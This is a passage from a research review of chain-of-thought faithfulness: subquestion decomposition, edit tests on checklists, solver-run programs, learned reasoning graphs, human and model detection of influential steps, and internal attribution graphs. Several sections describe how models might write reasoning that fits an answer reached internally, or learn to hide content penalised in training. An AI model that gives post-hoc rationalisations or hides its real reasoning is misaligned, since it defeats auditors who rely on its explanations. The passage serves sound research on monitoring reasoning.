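| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

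Answering each subquestion in a separate context did best on all three tests of faithfulness. Answering them all in one context gave mixed results. The model was much more likely than with prose to follow a planted mistake, which suggests it was using its written reasoning, but a biased prompt hurt it at least as much. Models normally write the outlines people see in one context, so a remark in the question can influence every part even when the model seems to have answered each one separately.

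Answering subquestions in isolation also removed much of the accuracy gain from reasoning. The model scored 79.7% when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning of its own. Prose reasoning added 6.3 points, and isolated subquestions added 2.1, about a third as much. Some questions are hard to split up without losing context that the later parts need.

### Editing a checklist and checking the answer

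Later work used stricter editing tests. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which a written structure fully determines the right answer. For example, if a teacher's checklist adds up to three points and someone ticks another two-point item, the grade should become five. The researchers asked 12 open models to write a structure and an answer, then edited the structure and asked for the answer again. The percentages below are averages of the per-model results.

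| Task | Structure | Answer matched the model's own structure | Answer matched both before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Marking checklist | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Yes/no subquestions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database-style query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Values at each step | 46% | 23% |

The fact-checking task is the closest to Radhakrishnan and colleagues' subquestions, though the models here answered all the subquestions in one context. The models could judge 82% of the claims correctly without subquestions, so they had another way to reach the answer. Somov and colleagues found a similar pattern on the programming task. Their largest model, with 235 billion parameters, matched its own step-by-step values before the edit in 74% of cases, but matched them both before and after the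 edit in only 16%. A capable model can work out the output directly from the program, so the trace may describe the calculation correctly even if the model didn't use it.

Most models followed an edit that introduced a mistake more reliably than one that corrected a mistake. That is worrying for a doctor or teacher who corrects a model's checklist and expects its conclusion to change to match. Part of the difference may arise because corrections were possible only on questions where the model had got the structure wrong, and those questions were probably harder.

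Telling the models that the structure might have been edited and should take priority gave inconsistent results. One Qwen model's score rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training it further on examples of following the edits worked better for grading, where its score reached 73%. On fact-checking, that training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92% but left its response to edits almost unchanged, so an auditor can't assume that a more accurate model relies more on the reasons it gives.

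The gap nearly disappeared when the models had to pass their structures to a tool that calculated the answer. Part of the improvement came from having the tool do a calculation that was hard for the models, such as adding up a weighted checklist. On the programming task, the tool also prevented the models from taking the shortcut of working out the answer directly from the code.

But this test checks only the link from the structure to the answer. A model could settle on a verdict first and then fill in the checklist so that the tool gives that verdict. The checklist would still pass every editing test.

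### Programs and logic run by a solver

Lyu and colleagues had proposed the same division of labour in 2023 and called it Faithful CoT. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), a model first translates the question into a formal language, and a separate problem-solving stage then works out the answer.

The solving stage is faithful because the solver receives only the program, so nothing else in the question can affect the result. Anyone can change a line, run the program again and see what difference it makes.

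The model still sees the whole question while it writes the program. Suppose the clinic manager's remark leads the model to leave out the fuel reserve. The solver divides 60 by 5, gets 12 hours and answers "yes". An editing test would confirm that the program produced that answer, but nothing in the program mentions the manager. Researchers would discover her influence only by comparing the programs the model writes with and without her remark.

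Ordinary translation errors enter at the same point. One system described in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) has the model translate each question several times and takes the most common answer. That helps with random slips but not with a misreading that most of the translations share.

The solver's answer may also be translated, as in *Logic-LM*, where a model or a set of rules turns it back into ordinary language. A person who reads only the translation can't tell whether it matches what the solver did, so an auditor should also be able to see the program.

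### Graphs that a model learns to write

A model can also learn to write its reasoning as a graph that software can run. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues trained four small models to do this. Some nodes hold numbers from the question, and others apply an operation to earlier nodes. Software runs the graph and takes the value of the last node as the answer. The training rewarded graphs that were valid, gave the right result and contained the same values as a reference graph.

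In the faithfulness tests, the models also wrote their own answer after the graph. On two sets of maths problems, these written answers ended up within half a point of the graphs' accuracy. This is weak evidence that the models used their graphs, because the training also rewarded agreement between the two answers. A harder test was to edit the graph and check whether the written answer still matched it. The answer matched both before and after an edit in 48% of cases in one maths set, 40% in the other and 52% in a set of logic problems. These rates were higher than before the reinforcement stage of training, but the graph still didn't explain the written answer in about half the cases.

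Senatorov and colleagues also took school maths problems and gave the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing new meanings, which they explained in the prompt. For example, *a* + *b* might mean 2*a* + 3*b*. When software ran one model's graphs, they gave the correct answer under the new meanings 44.3% of the time. The model's own written answers were correct 0.2% of the time, but they matched the answers under the symbols' usual meanings 42.0% of the time.

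Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model wrote a good graph and then gave an answer it had memorised. They also found signs that many of the original problems were in its training data. But the same figures would appear if the model used its graph and misread it by applying the usual meanings of the symbols, because the graph had not changed. That would also explain why the written answers matched the original ones about as often as the graphs were correct. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by editing a graph and checking whether the written answer is what ordinary arithmetic gives for the edited version.

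Either way, an auditor who looked only at the graph would miss the problem. Software can avoid it by taking the answer from the graph and ignoring the one the model writes.

### Links in a converted graph

None of this helps with a converted graph, because the original model never used it. Its links come from a reader's or a second model's view of which claims support which. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a text influenced later ones. They removed one sentence at a time from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model, had the model regenerate a later sentence, and counted the removed sentence as an influence if the later sentence's meaning changed.

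Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had influenced a target sentence. Only one had, and participants were also shown what the target would have become without it. On average, they picked the right sentence 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%, even though the best performers earned a bonus. Neither a background in science or technology nor taking longer over a question made a reliable difference. Pooling answers helped somewhat, with the most popular choice right 40% of the time on the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed.

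One example shows why the task was so hard. In a trace about a man's running routine, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the more obvious candidate, an earlier sentence that gives the same distance, made no difference because the model could get that figure from the question. A converter that linked the two statements about distance would map the argument sensibly but misidentify what influenced the target sentence.

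Levy and colleagues' results concern the wording of the next sentence, not the final answer. The models solved all the problems, which were easy, so removing a phrase such as "let me break this down" might change the order of the explanation without affecting the answer. The study therefore shows that people can't reliably tell how a trace unfolded, but not that they would do as badly at picking out the step that decided the answer.

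Du and colleagues did test influence on the answer, but the readers were language models. Consequential steps were rare, making up 1.8% of the steps in one set of traces, and models that simply read the traces found few of them. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task and checked the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked as most important. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential for the stronger models. In traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% were.

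This asymmetry makes some sense, because a small model often introduced its wrong answer at the very end, where a reader can easily find it. In a correct solution, the step that made the difference may look like any other. Du and colleagues suggest that the text contains little information about which steps influenced the answer, since even highly capable models did poorly at reading it after training. People may have knowledge that those models lacked, but Levy and colleagues' results give little reason to expect people to do better.

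Some converted graphs can't be maps of influence because they contain loops. Liu and colleagues distinguish whether one step supports another from whether the model actually relied on it. They point out that a model writes each step using only the question and the steps before it, so a loop would mean that some step depended on a later one. Banfi and colleagues merge repeated statements when they convert a trace, which can create loops where the model returns to an earlier result. These loops may still help a reader see that the model checked its work.

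Banfi and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a graph's shape alone whether the answer was right, and it succeeded 65% to 71% of the time. They calculated which steps mattered most to those predictions. When the classifier correctly predicted a right answer, the important steps came mostly in the first quarter of the trace, where the model planned its approach. They note that this explains the classifier's prediction, not the original model's answer. An interface that highlighted these steps as "important" would need to make that clear.

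### Graphs of the model's internal computation

Researchers can also draw an attribution graph of what happened inside the model. Its nodes are patterns of activity, and its links estimate how much each pattern contributed to another. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) made these graphs for individual steps in prose traces and compared the graphs of correct and incorrect steps.

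Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on structural features of these graphs, and it learned to predict which steps were wrong without a person reading the graphs. They also used their analysis to choose which of the model's internal features to change, and in some cases this corrected the faulty reasoning. That is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it suggests that some of the patterns they identified helped cause the errors.

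The patterns differed between types of reasoning task. A classifier that recognises errors in arithmetic may therefore be unreliable on a legal argument, and training a new one would require many legal steps already marked right or wrong. Where a classifier does work, it would flag a suspect step, but an auditor would still have to read the text to judge whether the warning was justified.

An internal graph could also help test a converted one. Suppose the model divided all 60 litres by 5 to get the clinic's 12-hour running time, but the converter links that time to the 40 litres the model should have used. Researchers could look inside the model for a contribution from the 40 litres. If they found none, that would suggest the converter added the link because a correct solution would include it. Attribution graphs are estimates, though, so a missing link would be a reason to run an editing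 test, not proof that the 40 litres had no influence.

### What it costs to force a format

A format can make reasoning easier to test but also make the reasoning worse. Senatorov and colleagues' results on five sets of problems show both effects. The table gives their four models' average scores after different kinds of training.

| Problems | Prose learned from worked solutions | Prose learned by reinforcement | Graphs learned by reinforcement |
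|---|---|---|---|
| School maths with redefined symbols | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| Computer-generated arithmetic | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| Competition maths | 40% | 61% | 19% |
| Science arguments | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Logic puzzles with proofs | 48% | 10% | 61% |

The models scored highest with graphs on four of the five sets, so a strict format doesn't always reduce accuracy. The scoring favoured graphs on the last two, where a response counted only if its proof matched a reference proof in detail. On competition maths, however, the models scored 42 points lower with graphs than with the better kind of prose, and lower than models trained to answer without reasoning, which scored 26%.

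Senatorov and colleagues attribute the gap partly to memorisation, because the models showed signs of having seen many of the competition problems and could have drawn on remembered solutions when writing prose. But competition maths also covers many topics that don't fit neatly into a graph of simple operations, and the researchers accept that their method suits only some kinds of reasoning. Testing the models on competition problems that none of them had seen would help separate the two explanations.

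A graph with very short labels might also lose a little accuracy because it leaves out ordinary wording. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* compared short and wordy traces that contained the same facts, operations and intermediate values. The wordier traces improved accuracy in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test, typically by 1 to 4 percentage points. Good explanations helped more than extra length. The advantage grew when the researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so the words seem to do more than repeat the calculation.

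A more serious concern is that requiring a format could hide the model's real reasoning. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in traces during training can teach models to leave it out without changing their behaviour. Rewarding graphs for looking right could have a similar effect, because a model could learn to write an acceptable graph to fit an answer it had reached internally. This becomes easier as models can do more without a trace. OpenAI reports that the range of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any written reasoning has greatly expanded.

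Having a solver compute the answer partly prevents this, since an answer the model reached internally has no effect unless the program also produces it. Developers may also be able to avoid rewarding a graph's appearance. When Senatorov and colleagues removed the reward for matching the reference graph, one model's accuracy on the redefined maths problems stayed at about 44%. The remaining rewards covered only the format and the result, which puts less pressure on the content of individual steps.

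The model could also reason in prose first and then write a program for the solver. This should avoid some of the accuracy loss that a strict format can cause, and it gives the auditor two versions to compare. Both the prose and the choice of program may still be unfaithful. But if the prose subtracts the clinic's fuel reserve and the program leaves it out, the auditor knows which line to question.
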